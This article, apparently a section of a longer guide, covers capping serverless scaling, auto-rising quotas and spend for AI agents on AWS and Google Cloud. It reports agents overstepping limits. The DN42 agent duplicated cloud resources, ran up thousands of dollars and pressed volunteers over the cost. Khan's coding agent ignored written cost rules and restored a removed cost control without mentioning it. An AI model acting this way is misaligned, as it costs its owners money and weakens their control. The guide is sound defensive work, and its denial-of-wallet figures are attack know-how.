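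Reserved concurrency limits this growth, but the part of Lambda that fetches messages doesn't account for the reservation, so it can fetch more messages than the function is allowed to process. Lambda throttles the excess, and those messages return to the queue to be retried. Each attempt may count toward the shop's delivery limit, in which case good messages end up in the dead-letter queue.

AWS therefore recommends a different setting, maximum concurrency, which limits only the queue trigger it is set on. If three queues feed the same function with a maximum of 20 each, the function can run 60 copies, and direct calls add more. The invoice search needs both settings, for example a maximum of 20 on its queue trigger and a reservation of 30 for the whole function. The reservation has to be higher than the trigger's maximum to keep the throttling from returning.

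According to the same page, the reservation for a standard queue must be at least 1,250, which is more than an account with the default pool has. That figure makes sense for a team that wants the queue to run at full speed. Teams with strict performance needs can also pay for provisioned mode on the trigger, which scales three times as fast and reaches a concurrency of 20,000, 16 times as high. Like provisioned concurrency, it is meant to increase speed, so anyone trying to contain a workload should check that it's off.

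A company can also run its functions on virtual machines in its own account with a Lambda variant called Lambda Managed Instances. The company sets a minimum and a maximum number of environments for each function, and the default minimum is three, according to AWS's *Scaling Lambda Managed Instances*. AWS charges for the machines plus a 15 percent fee, not for each request's duration, so the caps on machines matter again. Asynchronous calls and most queue triggers can run for up to 90 minutes here, compared with 15 on ordinary Lambda, so a stuck invoice search can hold its place six times as long.

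### MicroVMs

The support agent's program starts each MicroVM with the `run-microvm` command, and no autoscaler controls how many it starts, so a loop around that command can create a runaway number of them. *What you need to know about Lambda MicroVMs* points out that the customer's application has to manage the whole fleet, which includes recording which machine belongs to which customer and deciding when to clean up.

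The loop would eventually be stopped by a quota on the total memory configured for all machines. AWS's *Running and using MicroVMs* explains that memory use can burst to four times the quota, but only by letting each machine use more memory, not by allowing more machines. With a 400 GB quota and the default size of 2 GB, the shop can have 200 MicroVMs. If all of them are busy, they can use up to 1,600 GB in total, but a 201st won't start. To get 800 machines, the program would have to choose the smallest size in AWS's *MicroVM images*, 0.5 GB. The launch times below assume the default rate of five launches a second.

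| Configured memory | Peak memory | MicroVMs within 400 GB | Time to start them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 GB | 2 GB | 800 | 160 seconds |
| 1 GB | 4 GB | 400 | 80 seconds |
| 2 GB (default) | 8 GB | 200 | 40 seconds |
| 4 GB | 16 GB | 100 | 20 seconds |
| 8 GB | 32 GB | 50 | 10 seconds |

AWS charges the baseline rate while a MicroVM runs, plus extra for any usage above the baseline. The bill can therefore climb steeply while the number of machines stays at 200, and a graph of machine counts would not show the increase.

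In Virginia, Ohio, Oregon and Tokyo, the quota is 1,024 GB, enough for 512 machines of the default size, which can all launch in under two minutes. The launch rate has also become a weaker safeguard. In June 2026, AWS's *Lambda quotas* listed five launches a second as fixed, but under the current version customers can request more.

A more ordinary mistake is forgetting to terminate MicroVMs. On a normal day, with no loop or surge, the shop's agent starts an invoice search every 12 seconds. If each search gets its own MicroVM and nothing terminates it, the shop reaches 200 machines after 40 minutes, and every new search then fails. AWS ends each MicroVM after eight hours at most, which is too late to help.

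The run-microvm command has an optional maximum duration, from one second to eight hours. With a ten-minute maximum, starting a machine for one search every 12 seconds leaves at most 50 machines at a time, even if the cleanup code never works. This is probably the most useful setting for the shop, because it doesn't depend on the agent doing anything later.

Suspending an idle MicroVM reduces its cost to storage alone, but its memory still counts toward the quota, so 200 forgotten, suspended machines block new ones just as running ones do. AWS advises shorter idle times to free capacity faster, but it also describes the quota as freed only when a machine terminates. The shop can set a time after which Lambda terminates a suspended machine.

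Lambda also measures idleness by traffic to the machine's web address. A script that works for an hour without receiving a request looks idle, and Lambda may suspend it halfway through. For such jobs AWS advises turning off automatic suspension or allowing a longer idle time, but then a script stuck in a loop keeps running at full price until its maximum duration. With automatic resumption, an agent that checks on its old sandboxes every ten minutes keeps waking them up, and if the idle limit is 15 minutes, they are never suspended at all.

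The quota does not distinguish between customers, tickets or agents, so the shop has to enforce limits for each of them in the program that issues run-microvm. That program should refuse to start a fourth machine for a ticket that already has three open. A sensible limit depends on the work. AWS lists reinforcement learning, where every run gets a fresh environment, among the uses for MicroVMs, and a team doing that could start thousands of machines a day in normal operation.

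### Web Functions

A Web Function suits a service that spends its time waiting. One environment handles up to 64 requests at once by default, so the slow lookup would need ten environments of 2 GB each instead of 610. AWS doesn't charge for processor time while a request waits for an outside response, but it charges for memory as long as the environment exists.

Because waiting costs little, it is easy to overlook that the function has no cap. Unless the shop sets a maximum number of environments, only the account's limit of 2,000 virtual CPUs constrains the function. At two virtual CPUs per environment, that allows 1,000 environments and 64,000 simultaneous requests. If each request waits 12 seconds for a language model, the function makes more than 5,000 model calls a second. The model provider would probably refuse most of them, but the shop would pay for the rest, and the provider would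 also refuse model calls from the shop's other programs.

The maximum can be from 2 to 10,000. It applies separately to each endpoint (the web address where requests arrive) in each region. A function may have ten endpoints. With a maximum of 10 on each and copies in three regions, it could reach 300 environments.

Each endpoint also has an optional rate limit. Setting the limit to zero blocks all traffic, and the lowest value above zero is 100 requests a second. That is twice what the support agent normally sends, so a faulty agent could double its traffic before the limit had any effect.

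### Google Cloud Run

Cloud Run limits each revision, or deployed version of a service, to 100 instances by default, according to Google Cloud's *Set maximum instances for services*. The shop can set a maximum for the revision, the whole service, or both, in which case the lower one applies. Google recommends the service-level maximum for most cases. It takes effect immediately, while the revision-level maximum requires a new deployment.

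The command-line options for the two are easy to mix up. `--max` sets the service's maximum, and `--max-instances` sets the revision's. Using `--max-instances` during a runaway creates a new revision, but the old revision keeps its old limit until it has finished its requests.

Google Cloud's *About maximum instances* suggests starting with a maximum of 3 and raising it if requests fail. Whether 3 is enough depends on how many requests each instance handles at once and how long they take. At 20 per instance, three instances handle 60 requests at once. That allows 300 requests a second if each takes 0.2 seconds, but only about five a second if each takes 12.2 seconds. The advice suits a new service with quick responses, but an agent that waits for a model will need a higher maximum from the start.

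The number of requests allowed per instance matters as much as the maximum number of instances. A developer might reduce it from 20 to 1 so that two customers' data never share an instance. The slow lookup would then need 610 instances instead of 31 and would immediately hit the default maximum of 100.

Google's documentation describes several ways in which a service can exceed its maximum:

- During a sudden surge, Cloud Run may briefly create more instances than the limit allows. Google advises setting the maximum somewhat lower if, for example, a database can't tolerate the extra connections.
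- After a deployment, the old revision finishes its requests while the new one takes new traffic, and each has its own limit. A service with a maximum of 5 can have 10 instances during this time.
- A tagged revision, which has its own address for testing, counts toward the service's maximum only if it also receives a share of the normal traffic.

The doubling lasts until the old requests finish, which may take many minutes for an agent. If a coding agent deploys a new version every five minutes and requests take twenty, several old revisions could overlap, each with its own instances. Tagged revisions may be worse, because if an agent creates one for every experiment, each could scale up to the default limit of 100 instances.

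Splitting traffic between revisions makes the cap more useful, because Cloud Run divides the service's maximum instances among revisions in proportion to their traffic. Suppose the shop's lookup has a maximum of 10 instances and the version with the model call goes to one customer in ten. That version gets one instance, which can handle 20 requests at once, but it needs to handle 61. About two thirds of its requests fail, or 7 percent of all lookups, and the shop learns of the problem before the other 90 percent of customers get the new version.

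Google Cloud's pages give different figures for how long a request waits when every instance is busy. One gives 30 seconds, while the documentation on scaling gives ten seconds or 3.5 times the startup time. The agent's deadline should allow for the longer figure, or the agent may time out and retry while its first request is still waiting. For services that respond to events, Cloud Run saves the events until it has capacity, so a cap creates the same kind of backlog as on Lambda.

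All Cloud Run services in a region also share CPU and memory quotas. With Google's example quota of 1,000 virtual CPUs, a service that uses one CPU per instance could have its maximum set to 1,000 instances. If a fault then drove it to that maximum, the other services couldn't grow. The default maximum of 100 instances makes this less likely than on Lambda, though ten such services at their defaults could still use the whole quota.

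In commands, caps for the shop's serverless workloads might look like this:

```bash
# At most 100 lookups at once
aws lambda put-function-concurrency \
  --function-name order-lookup \
  --reserved-concurrent-executions 100

# At most 20 invoice searches from this queue
aws lambda update-event-source-mapping \
  --uuid "$INVOICE_QUEUE_TRIGGER" \
  --scaling-config MaximumConcurrency=20

# A sandbox that ends after ten minutes
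aws lambda-microvms run-microvm \
  --image-identifier "$SCRIPT_IMAGE" \
  --maximum-duration-in-seconds 600

# At most 30 instances of the agent on Cloud Run
gcloud run services update support-agent --max 30
```

### What a full pool costs

In Virginia, Lambda costs $0.0000166667 per GB-second on standard processors, according to AWS. If a runaway fills the default pool with functions of 2 GB each, the hourly cost is

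1,000 × 2 GB × 3,600 seconds × $0.0000166667 = $120.

That comes to $2,880 a day. On AWS's cheaper Arm processors, it would cost $96 an hour. The free allowance of 400,000 GB-seconds a month lasts 200 seconds at this rate.

| Concurrency cap | Per hour | Over a 60-hour weekend | Over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.20 | $72 | $864 |
| 100 | $12 | $720 | $8,640 |
| 1,000 | $120 | $7,200 | $86,400 |

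A concurrency cap limits the rate of spending, but the total also depends on how long the function keeps running. With a cap of 100, the bill still reaches $2,880, but in ten days instead of one. Limiting the total also requires something that ends the work, such as a limit on jobs per ticket, a spend cap, or a person who acts on an alert.

Even the hourly rate stays fixed only if the memory setting doesn't change. A function can have up to 10 GB, and raising it from 2 GB to 10 GB increases the cost from $120 to $600 an hour with no additional requests. An agent trying to fix a slow function might well do this, because Lambda allocates processor power in proportion to memory.

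The table also leaves out the cost of the services the function calls. If each invocation makes one 12-second model call that costs one cent, a full pool makes 300,000 calls an hour. Those calls cost $3,000, 25 times as much as the Lambda environments that wait for them.

Shorter tasks make this worse under the same cap. If each call takes one second, 1,000 environments make 3.6 million calls an hour, while the Lambda charge for duration is still $120. The shop should therefore add a rate limit wherever a capped function calls a service that charges per request.

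### Denial of wallet

An attacker can cause these costs on purpose by sending traffic to a pay-per-use service to run up its owner's bill, which security researchers call denial of wallet. The Yo-Yo attack relies on machines that stay on after each burst, but an ordinary Lambda function costs nothing between requests, so pausing gains the attacker little. Long-running requests work better. The table shows how many requests it takes to fill the default pool and keep the bill at $120 an hour.

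| Time per request | Requests per second to fill the pool | Cost of each request at 2 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 5,000 | $0.000007 |
| 12.2 seconds | 82 | $0.0004 |
| 900 seconds | 1.1 | $0.03 |

The model call the developer added to the lookup made the function 61 times easier to attack. If an attacker can make requests hang until Lambda's maximum timeout of 15 minutes, a little over one request a second is enough to use up the concurrency limit, and a filter that looks for floods of traffic would not catch it. A faulty agent can produce the same pattern by calling a function that waits for a service that never responds.

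Shortening the timeout is the least disruptive defense. With a 30-second limit on the lookup, filling the pool takes 33 requests a second instead of 1.1. The lookup rarely needs more than 15 seconds, so few customer requests would time out.

Lowering the concurrency cap reduces the potential bill but also makes the shop less available during an attack. At a cap of 100, the attack costs the shop at most $12 an hour, but the attacker needs only a tenth of the traffic to reach the cap, and then Lambda starts rejecting customers' requests. A per-caller rate limit at the gateway makes it harder for one source to use all the available concurrency. The same limit works for the shop's own agent, which can also have its own copy of the function, as with the invoice service.

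An attack or a fault can also stay below the cap. One hung request every ten seconds occupies 90 environments, just under a limit of 100. Lambda doesn't throttle any requests, so an alarm on throttling doesn't go off, and the shop pays $10.80 an hour, or $7,776 over 30 days. A 30-second timeout would reduce the 30-day cost to about $260.

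## Quotas that rise with use

Several of the shop's workloads have no maximum of their own, so the provider's quota is the last limit on the bill. If its NodePool has no limit, Karpenter adds machines until it reaches that quota, and a loop that starts MicroVMs continues until it reaches the account's memory quota. However, both AWS and Google Cloud can raise quotas automatically when use comes near them. A runaway workload reaches its quota within minutes, and that use can trigger an increase.

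Suppose a provider raises a quota by 10 percent whenever use exceeds 80 percent of it. The shop has a quota of 100 virtual machines and needs 150 during the courier strike. The quota rises in seven steps to 195 and stops there, because 150 machines are only 77 percent of 195. But if a fault keeps starting machines until it reaches the quota, it fills 100 places, then 110, then 121, and the quota keeps rising because use returns to 100 percent after every increase. The HPA also keeps adding replicas when they don't lower its reading, but it stops at maxReplicas, while here the maximum itself rises.

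If nobody lowers the quota after the strike, a fault in a quiet week, when the shop needs 60 machines, can add 135 more instead of 40.

### Requests at 80 and 95 percent on AWS

AWS (2025) introduced automatic quota management on October 7, 2025. At first, it only warned customers who were close to a quota. On November 25, AWS (2025) added automatic increases so that customers could grow "without the risk of unexpected service interruptions".

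The shop has to turn the feature on and choose one of the two modes described in AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management*. Notify Only sends warnings at 80 and 95 percent use. Notify and Auto-Adjust requests a larger quota at both levels but sends a usage warning only at 95 percent.

If AWS approves the request made at 80 percent, use may never reach the 95 percent that triggers a warning. With 81 of 100 machines in use, raising the quota to 120 brings use back down to about two thirds. A steadily growing workload could go through repeated increases this way without a usage warning. According to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions*, customers receive a notice of each request's result, though the comparison of the two modes mentions only notices of failed requests. The shop can also look up the request history for each quota. Approved requests are the main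 concern for anyone relying on the quota as a cap, because they raise it.

AWS doesn't state how large the increases are, how soon one can follow another or what the maximum quota is. It also gives no reasons when it refuses an automatic request. A manual request for the same quota may still succeed, because support staff can consider the customer's circumstances.

### Google's quota adjuster

Google Cloud's equivalent, the quota adjuster, is available only for projects with enough past use to base predictions on, so a new project for an agent can't use it at first. Google Cloud says that once the shop has enabled the adjuster, it checks whether peak use has approached the quota "during a specified duration". If so, it tries to raise the quota, typically by 10 to 20 percent. Because the adjuster looks at peak use, a burst of a few minutes might count as much as a busy week. Google doesn't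 specify the duration or how close to the quota the peak has to come.

The adjuster never lowers a quota. It supports more than a hundred quotas, including most of those that would stop a runaway agent: CPUs, GPUs, virtual machines, the total CPU that Cloud Run may use in a region, and requests per minute to Google's language models. Enabling it for a project covers every supported quota, including any that Google adds support for later. A company can also enable it for a folder of projects or the whole organization, so someone who later creates a project for an agent may not know that its quotas can rise.

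It does not change quotas that have a manual cap. Customers can set a Google Cloud quota below its current value to restrict a resource, and this is the simplest way to keep the quota fixed.

Google offers two ready-made alerts for the adjuster, one for every adjustment and one for failed adjustments only. A team worried about outages needs only the failure alert, but a team that depends on the quota to contain an agent needs the alert for every adjustment.

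### New AWS accounts

AWS starts new accounts with reduced Lambda quotas and raises them automatically based on use, without anyone turning on a feature. This applies to function concurrency, MicroVM memory, and the virtual CPUs and request rate of Web Functions. AWS's quota page doesn't give the starting values or how much use triggers an increase.

If a company opens a separate account to try out an agent, a loop that fills the low starting quotas counts as use and can cause them to rise, so the account is less safe for experiments than those quotas suggest. Some settings don't change with the quota, such as a maximum concurrency on each queue trigger, a maximum number of environments on each Web Function endpoint and a maximum duration for each MicroVM. The company should set these before the first experiment.

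AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* describes similar quotas for ordinary virtual machines. They are measured in virtual CPUs and rise automatically with use, and the document mentions no way to opt out. In AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, the default quota is 5 virtual CPUs for standard machines and zero for GPU machines. A quota of zero can't rise through use, so customers have to request an increase before they can run their first GPU machine.

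In *Description of automatic increase of spot instance quotas*, a 2024 exchange on AWS's question forum, the person answering found no published criteria for these increases and doubted that AWS Support would reveal them. AWS has been more specific about Fargate, its service for running containers without managing machines. A new account's Fargate limit can rise to 4,000 virtual CPUs, according to AWS's *Migrating Fargate service quotas to vCPU-based quotas*. That is enough for 16,000 of the smallest containers, so the limit gives a small company little protection, although the company can use it to calculate the worst case.

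### How far a quota can climb in a weekend

A quota of 100 passes 1,000 after 25 increases of 10 percent or 13 of 20 percent. How long this takes depends on the interval between increases, which neither provider publishes. The table shows the interval's effect. It assumes that a fault fills a quota of 100 machines on Friday evening and runs for 60 hours, that each machine costs 20 cents an hour, and that the provider approves every increase.

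| Increases | Machines at the end | Cost of the weekend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $1,200 |
| 10% once a day | 121 | $1,300 |
| 20% once a day | 144 | $1,400 |
| 10% every three hours | 612 | $3,440 |
| 20% every three hours | 3,195 | $11,200 |

A quota that rises once a day protects the shop over a weekend almost as well as a fixed one. It protects less well if the fault goes unnoticed for longer, because daily increases of 20 percent take the quota past 1,000 machines in 13 days.

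The three-hour interval is a guess based on the only independent test of the AWS feature among these sources. *How to Monitor and Auto Adjust AWS Service Quotas?* (Wittig, 2026) found that AWS took between one and three hours to detect that use had reached a quota. Wittig also created 50 interfaces in AppSync, an AWS service for building data interfaces, to fill that quota and trigger an increase. AWS didn't raise the quota and had not explained why when Wittig published the results in January 2026. The test covered one quota, two months after the feature launched, and AWS may have repaired the feature since, so the failed increase isn't a reliable cap.

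Quotas also rise more slowly because AWS monitors only some of them and can adjust only some of those. For DynamoDB, Wittig found that AWS monitored three quotas and could adjust none of them.

The delay does help against a fast runaway. An HPA with a very high maximum can pass a thousand replicas in a little over two minutes, while the quota stays fixed for at least an hour. If someone responds to an alert within that hour, the automatic increase makes no difference. The quota does less to limit a slow fault, because each increase arrives before the workload reaches the current limit.

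Small quota increases may also get less review than a large one. According to AWS's *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management*, AWS often approves smaller increases automatically, while larger requests may go to its support staff. A request to go from 100 machines to 1,000 would therefore probably reach a person, who might ask what the machines are for. Twenty-five successive increases of 10 percent would also take the quota past 1,000, but they might all be approved without anyone reviewing them.

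Google says it sometimes denies a quota increase because it can't raise the quota beyond a certain value for a project, resource or region. It doesn't publish those values, so the shop can't use them to calculate its largest possible bill. They probably depend more on Google's capacity than on what the customer can afford.

### What a full quota can break

The providers have good reasons for raising quotas. *Automating GCP quota monitoring across multiple projects*, by the Norwegian retailer Coop, describes two failures. In May 2026, one of Coop's networks on Google Cloud exceeded a quota for routes, the entries that determine where network traffic goes. Google Cloud dropped the excess routes without an alert, and traffic meant for Coop's own data centers went to the internet gateway and was lost. A couple of production services went down, and finding the cause took a long time because nothing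 indicated that a quota was involved.

In the other case, disk storage grew from 900 GB to its limit of 1,000 GB during a Kubernetes update. Nobody noticed until new workloads failed to start.

Google lists both disk storage and this kind of route among the quotas the adjuster supports, so automatic increases might have prevented both incidents. The disk case is clearer, since a 10 percent increase would have raised the limit from 1,000 GB to 1,100 GB. Coop had to open a support ticket to raise the route quota, so an automatic request might have failed.

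Coop instead built alerts that cover about 300 projects and warn at 80 percent of a quota. This was difficult because Google Cloud reports quotas through two separate systems of metrics. Alerts on the more general system would have missed the routes. The other system has over 370 metrics in 28 services, so Coop wrote a program that finds them and generates the alerts. When an alert goes off, the team checks what is using the resource, which an automatic increase would not do, and raises the quota if the use is legitimate.

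AWS offers automatic quota increases, and its guidance lists failing to adjust quotas as a common mistake. AWS says a company can automate requests for quota increases for critical workloads, but should test the automation for "runaway action such as a growth feedback loop". It recommends running that test in a non-production account with lower thresholds.

Neither of Coop's failures involved a quota on computing power. Unneeded routes add little to a company's bill, while a missing route can take down a service. Surplus CPUs, GPUs and model calls can be very expensive. The case for raising quotas automatically is therefore strong for resources like routes but much weaker for computing power, especially where an agent decides how much to use.

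### A spend cap that follows payments

Dollar limits can also rise with use. The Gemini API, through which programs call Google's language models, has a monthly spending cap for each billing account. The cap depends on how much the customer has paid in the past, according to Google's *Billing*.

| Tier | Condition | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An active billing account | $250 |
| 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since the first payment | $2,000 |
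| 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

In each of the first two tiers, the amount that qualifies an account for the next tier is lower than the tier's cap. An account over a month old can therefore leave Tier 2 before reaching the $2,000 cap, if Google collects the qualifying $1,000 while the spending continues. Upgrades usually take effect within ten minutes of payment.

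Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that this happened to Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia. An attacker found a Cloud Run service that Davies had published months earlier and sent over 60,000 requests through it overnight. When the charges passed $1,000, Google moved the account from Tier 2 to Tier 3 without telling Davies. Google had charged A$10,000 to the credit card by the time a budget alert arrived the next morning, and it charged another A$15,000 while Davies was talking to customer support. The bill came to about $18,400, which Google later appears to have waived. The tier rules don't depend on who sends the requests, so an AI support agent stuck in a loop would raise the cap too.

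*Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Google reimbursed two customers after similar cases but kept the automatic increases. Google has a reason to keep them, because a low cap can interrupt legitimate use. In a forum post titled *Tier 3→1 auto-downgrade every ~11 days despite correct billing*, a developer reported that Google kept moving a paid-up account down to Tier 1, and that each time the lower cap cut off a voice service that 22 businesses used.

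Customers can set a separate spending cap for each project, which doesn't rise with the tier. Stephen and Babar (2026) say in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that the cap stays the same until the customer changes it. Enforcement lags by about ten minutes, and Google warns that long agent sessions may exceed the cap. If an agent spends $50 an hour on model calls, a ten-minute delay adds only about $8.

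Calls stop soon after a prepaid balance reaches zero, unless the account reloads automatically, as Google recommends to avoid interruptions. In Google's example, the account buys another $100 of credit whenever the balance falls below $30. At $50 an hour, the agent would trigger a payment every two hours. Ten payments would total $1,000 in 20 hours, enough to qualify an older account for Tier 3. The shop can set a monthly limit on automatic reloads, and it should do so when running an agent.

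### Budgets and detectors that learn from the past

A budget alert can follow past spending too. Suppose the shop automatically sets each month's budget at 120 percent of the average spending for the previous three months, so that nobody has to update it. Spending that grows by 9 percent a month never exceeds this budget, so $1,000 a month can grow to about $2,800 after a year and about $7,900 after two years without triggering an alert.

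A sudden rise does trigger alerts, but they stop even if nobody fixes the cause. If a fault raises monthly spending from $1,000 to $3,000, the budgets for the next four months are $1,200, $2,000, $2,800 and $3,600. Spending exceeds the budget for three months and is under it in the fourth, although the fault still costs $2,000 a month. If the first three alerts went to someone on leave or to an old address, the shop gets no further alerts.

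Anomaly detectors, which estimate normal spending from past data and report departures from it, have the same weakness over shorter periods. A simple detector might report any day on which spending is more than 30 percent above the average of the previous 14 days. It would miss steady growth of 3.5 percent a day, which increases spending 22-fold in 90 days. Better detectors account for weekly and seasonal patterns, but any detector that keeps updating its baseline can end up treating a gradual change as normal.

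An agent's usage can grow gradually in several ways. An agent might add notes from each conversation to the instructions it sends with every model call, so that each call costs slightly more than the last. Or the average number of further jobs that each job starts could rise from 0.8 to 0.9 over a few months, which doubles the computing. A second alert at a fixed amount, say $2,000 a month, would catch both. Someone would have to raise that amount by hand as the business grows, and would have to ask why spending has gone up.

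### Automatic, excluded or fixed

For each quota, the shop should compare what breaks if the quota fills up with what it costs if a fault fills it.

| Quota | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Routes and firewall rules | Automatic | Running out can break the network, and a surplus costs little |
| Disk storage for the shop's main systems | Automatic, with an alert at each increase | A full quota stops new workloads, and normal growth is slow |
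| CPUs and virtual machines for the agent | Fixed | A fault can fill the quota within minutes |
| GPUs the agent doesn't use | Fixed at zero | Any use is a mistake |
| Model requests per minute | Fixed | The calls can cost far more than the machines that make them |

On Google Cloud, the shop can leave the adjuster on and set a manual cap on each quota in the last three rows. For APIs that charge by the request, Google Cloud's *Capping API usage* explains how to lower the request limit.

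AWS's automatic management has no manual cap of this kind, but the shop can exclude individual quotas from it. An excluded quota also loses its usage warnings, according to AWS's *Excluding service quotas from Service Quotas Automatic Management*, so the shop then needs its own alarm. Exclusion may not be enough for virtual machines, because EC2 raises those quotas separately. The shop has to cap the number of machines with the maximum on the Auto Scaling group or the limit in Karpenter.

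It is simpler to give the agent its own AWS account and its own Google Cloud project. The shop's main account can then have automatic increases for everything, while the agent's account gets warnings only:

```bash
# AWS, in the agent's account: warn at 80% and 95%, request nothing
aws service-quotas start-auto-management \
  --opt-in-level ACCOUNT --opt-in-type NotifyOnly

# Google Cloud, in the agent's project: turn the adjuster off
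gcloud quotas adjuster settings update \
  --project=support-agent --enablement=disabled
```

A fixed quota should be somewhat higher than the autoscalers' maximums, so that it stops only what those maximums don't cover, such as machines the agent rents directly. The shop's cluster needs 304 CPUs on the busiest day the shop has planned for, when all 150 pods are running. With a quota of 400 CPUs, a warning set at 80 percent comes at 320, so any warning means that something unplanned is running.

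Someone has to raise a fixed quota before the extra capacity is needed. In a test for AWS's *Scale to 15000 tasks in a single Amazon Elastic Container Service cluster*, an increase took a day to take effect, and a large request may take longer. The shop should ask for its December quota in November and lower it again in January where the provider allows that. This assumes that the agent has no permission to change the quota.

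## Keeping the limits out of the agent's hands

A fixed quota of 400 CPUs gives little protection if the agent can request an increase to 4,000. The support agent doesn't need that permission, but the shop also has a coding agent that edits its configuration files, and the shop may want another agent to handle outages at night. Agents like these are operators, and they can exceed a limit in two ways. They can edit the limit, for example by raising maxReplicas for the invoice workers from 30 to 1,000, or they can create more copies of the object that has the limit. If a group of virtual machines has a maximum of 10, six such groups can run 60 machines while each stays within its maximum.

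### The DN42 incident

The $6,531.30 bill that Lan Tian described came from copies. DN42 is a network of hobbyists who practice running internet infrastructure. On May 9, 2026, an agent asked DN42's administrators to register it as a member because its instructions didn't allow it to write code in git repositories (shared stores of code). The agent's owner wanted an index of the network and had given the agent an AWS key that expired the following week. The administrators referred the agent to the guide and told it to ask its owner for permission.

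According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), the owner agreed, and the agent then proposed to scan a range of 2¹²⁰ addresses every hour at a combined 100 gigabits per second. One participant estimated that scanning a single subnet of 2⁶⁴ addresses at that speed would take on the order of a thousand years, so no number of machines would have been enough.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that the agent created five m8g.12xlarge machines with 48 virtual CPUs each, along with load balancers and Lambda functions. The agent defined them in a template for CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates a set of resources from one file. It then applied the template repeatedly, so the runaway bill came from duplicate resources rather than from an autoscaler.

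The agent cited the cost of the machines as a reason to hurry, telling the volunteers that the machines were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". Meanwhile, the volunteers had decided to waste as much of the agent's budget as they could. After about a day, the owner noticed the charge on their card and stopped the agent. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the work.

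At the earlier examples' rate of 20 cents an hour for 8 CPUs, five such machines cost $144 a day, so one copy of the template accounts for only a small part of the bill. A participant later complained in chat about "30 aws servers", which would be six copies, but that figure wasn't a count. Network traffic and the other services presumably made up part of the rest.

A maximum of five machines per group would not have helped, because each copy of the template would have created another group. An account-wide quota would have worked better. One copy needs 240 virtual CPUs, so a quota of 300 would have allowed the first copy and blocked the second, unless AWS raised the quota as use grew.

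InfoQ recommends giving each agent its own AWS account and restricting that account with a service control policy. The company's central account imposes the policy, and an administrator in the agent's account can't remove it. The policy can, for example, deny large machine types. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant whom InfoQ quotes, says that an agent limited to small machines "caps its own damage". That is true of a single launch, but a loop can start 24 machines with 2 CPUs each instead of one with 48, so the shop also needs a limit on total CPUs.

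The owner planned to give the next agent a restricted key and limit its scanning to 100 megabits per second. The scanning limit alone wouldn't have stopped the agent from renting more machines. Short-lived keys help only if they expire before an agent can spend much, and the key in this case still had days left when the bill arrived.

### Written rules and enforced limits

Khan's *AI School Fees* (2026) is a first-hand account of a coding agent that ignored written cost rules. Khan was building a company application on Microsoft's Azure cloud with the Cosmos DB database. Customers reserve Cosmos DB throughput in request units per second (RU/s), and the first 1,000 RU/s were free. The project's documents contained instructions for the agent to stay within the free allowance, labelled "non-negotiable" in one document.

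On February 7, the agent wrote a setup script that reserved 400 RU/s for each of ten containers (similar to tables) in each of two databases, for a total of 8,000 RU/s. Khan had wanted a single database whose containers shared 400 RU/s. Khan learned of the problem from billing alerts and had documented a cleanup by February 22. Six days later, Khan removed the cloud database used for development, leaving one database with 600 RU/s.

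On March 3, the agent restored the code that could create the development database. The change was part of a feature for fiscal years that added 3,425 lines, and it was missing from the description. Khan counts this as the second time the agent provisioned expensive throughput, but Khan's figures show that reserved throughput stayed at 600 RU/s. Running the restored code could have added 400 RU/s, which would have used up the free allowance exactly. The agent apparently thought the code was missing by mistake and undid a cost control without trying to get around it.

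Khan then added checks to the code, so the setup script now stops with an error if someone asks for a cloud development database, and the application crashes if it tries to connect to one. Khan concludes that code enforces rules that would be "suggestions" if written in prose.

That is only partly right, because these checks are in the code that the agent edits. An agent that undid one cost control in a large change could undo another. Khan published the account four days after adding the checks, too soon to know whether they will last. Azure can also limit the total throughput of a Cosmos DB account. If the agent's credentials don't let it change that setting, its code edits can't remove the limit.

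Written instructions still have some value. The DN42 agent followed its rule about git and asked for permission, though it had apparently received no rule about money. A line in the prompt that forbids more than 30 replicas takes almost no effort to add and may prevent many mistakes. But the shop can't use it to calculate its largest possible bill, because nothing stops the agent from ignoring it.

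### Permissions to withhold

The table lists the main permissions that let an agent change its own limits or create objects outside them.

| Platform | What the agent could do | Permission to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Raise an HPA's maximum, delete the HPA or add another | Write access to `horizontalpodautoscalers` |
| Kubernetes | Set the number of replicas directly | Write access to `deployments` and `deployments/scale` |
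| Kubernetes | Change shared limits or avoid them | Write access to `resourcequotas`, `nodepools` and `namespaces` |
| AWS machines | Resize or copy a group | `autoscaling:UpdateAutoScalingGroup`, `autoscaling:CreateAutoScalingGroup` |
| AWS machines | Rent machines outside any group | `ec2:RunInstances`, `ec2:CreateFleet`, `cloudformation:CreateStack` |
| Lambda | Change or delete reserved concurrency | `lambda:PutFunctionConcurrency`, `lambda:DeleteFunctionConcurrency` |
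| Lambda | Allow recursion | `lambda:PutFunctionRecursionConfig` |
| AWS quotas | Request an increase | `servicequotas:RequestServiceQuotaIncrease`, `support:CreateCase` |
| Google Cloud machines | Resize a group or change its maximum | `compute.instanceGroupManagers.update`, `compute.autoscalers.update` |
| Cloud Run | Change a service's maximum | `run.services.update` |
| Google Cloud quotas | Request an increase | `cloudquotas.quotas.update` |

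The permission to delete reserved concurrency is easy to overlook. Deleting the lookup function's cap of 100 returns the function to the shared pool of 1,000. The list includes the support permission because customers can also request a larger quota by opening a support case.

Kubernetes permissions can only grant access, so a broad role gives the agent whatever a narrower role left out. The built-in `edit` role, an obvious choice for a coding agent, includes write access to HPAs and Deployments. On AWS, an explicit denial overrides any grant, so the shop can deny the whole list in the agent's account.

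An agent may also be able to use another identity's permissions. The support agent has to create Jobs for its invoice searches, and a pod can run under any service account (an identity for programs) in its namespace. If one of those accounts can change HPAs, the agent can start a Job that does so. The agent's namespace should therefore contain no such account. On AWS, the shop should also not give the agent permission to edit access policies or create new keys.

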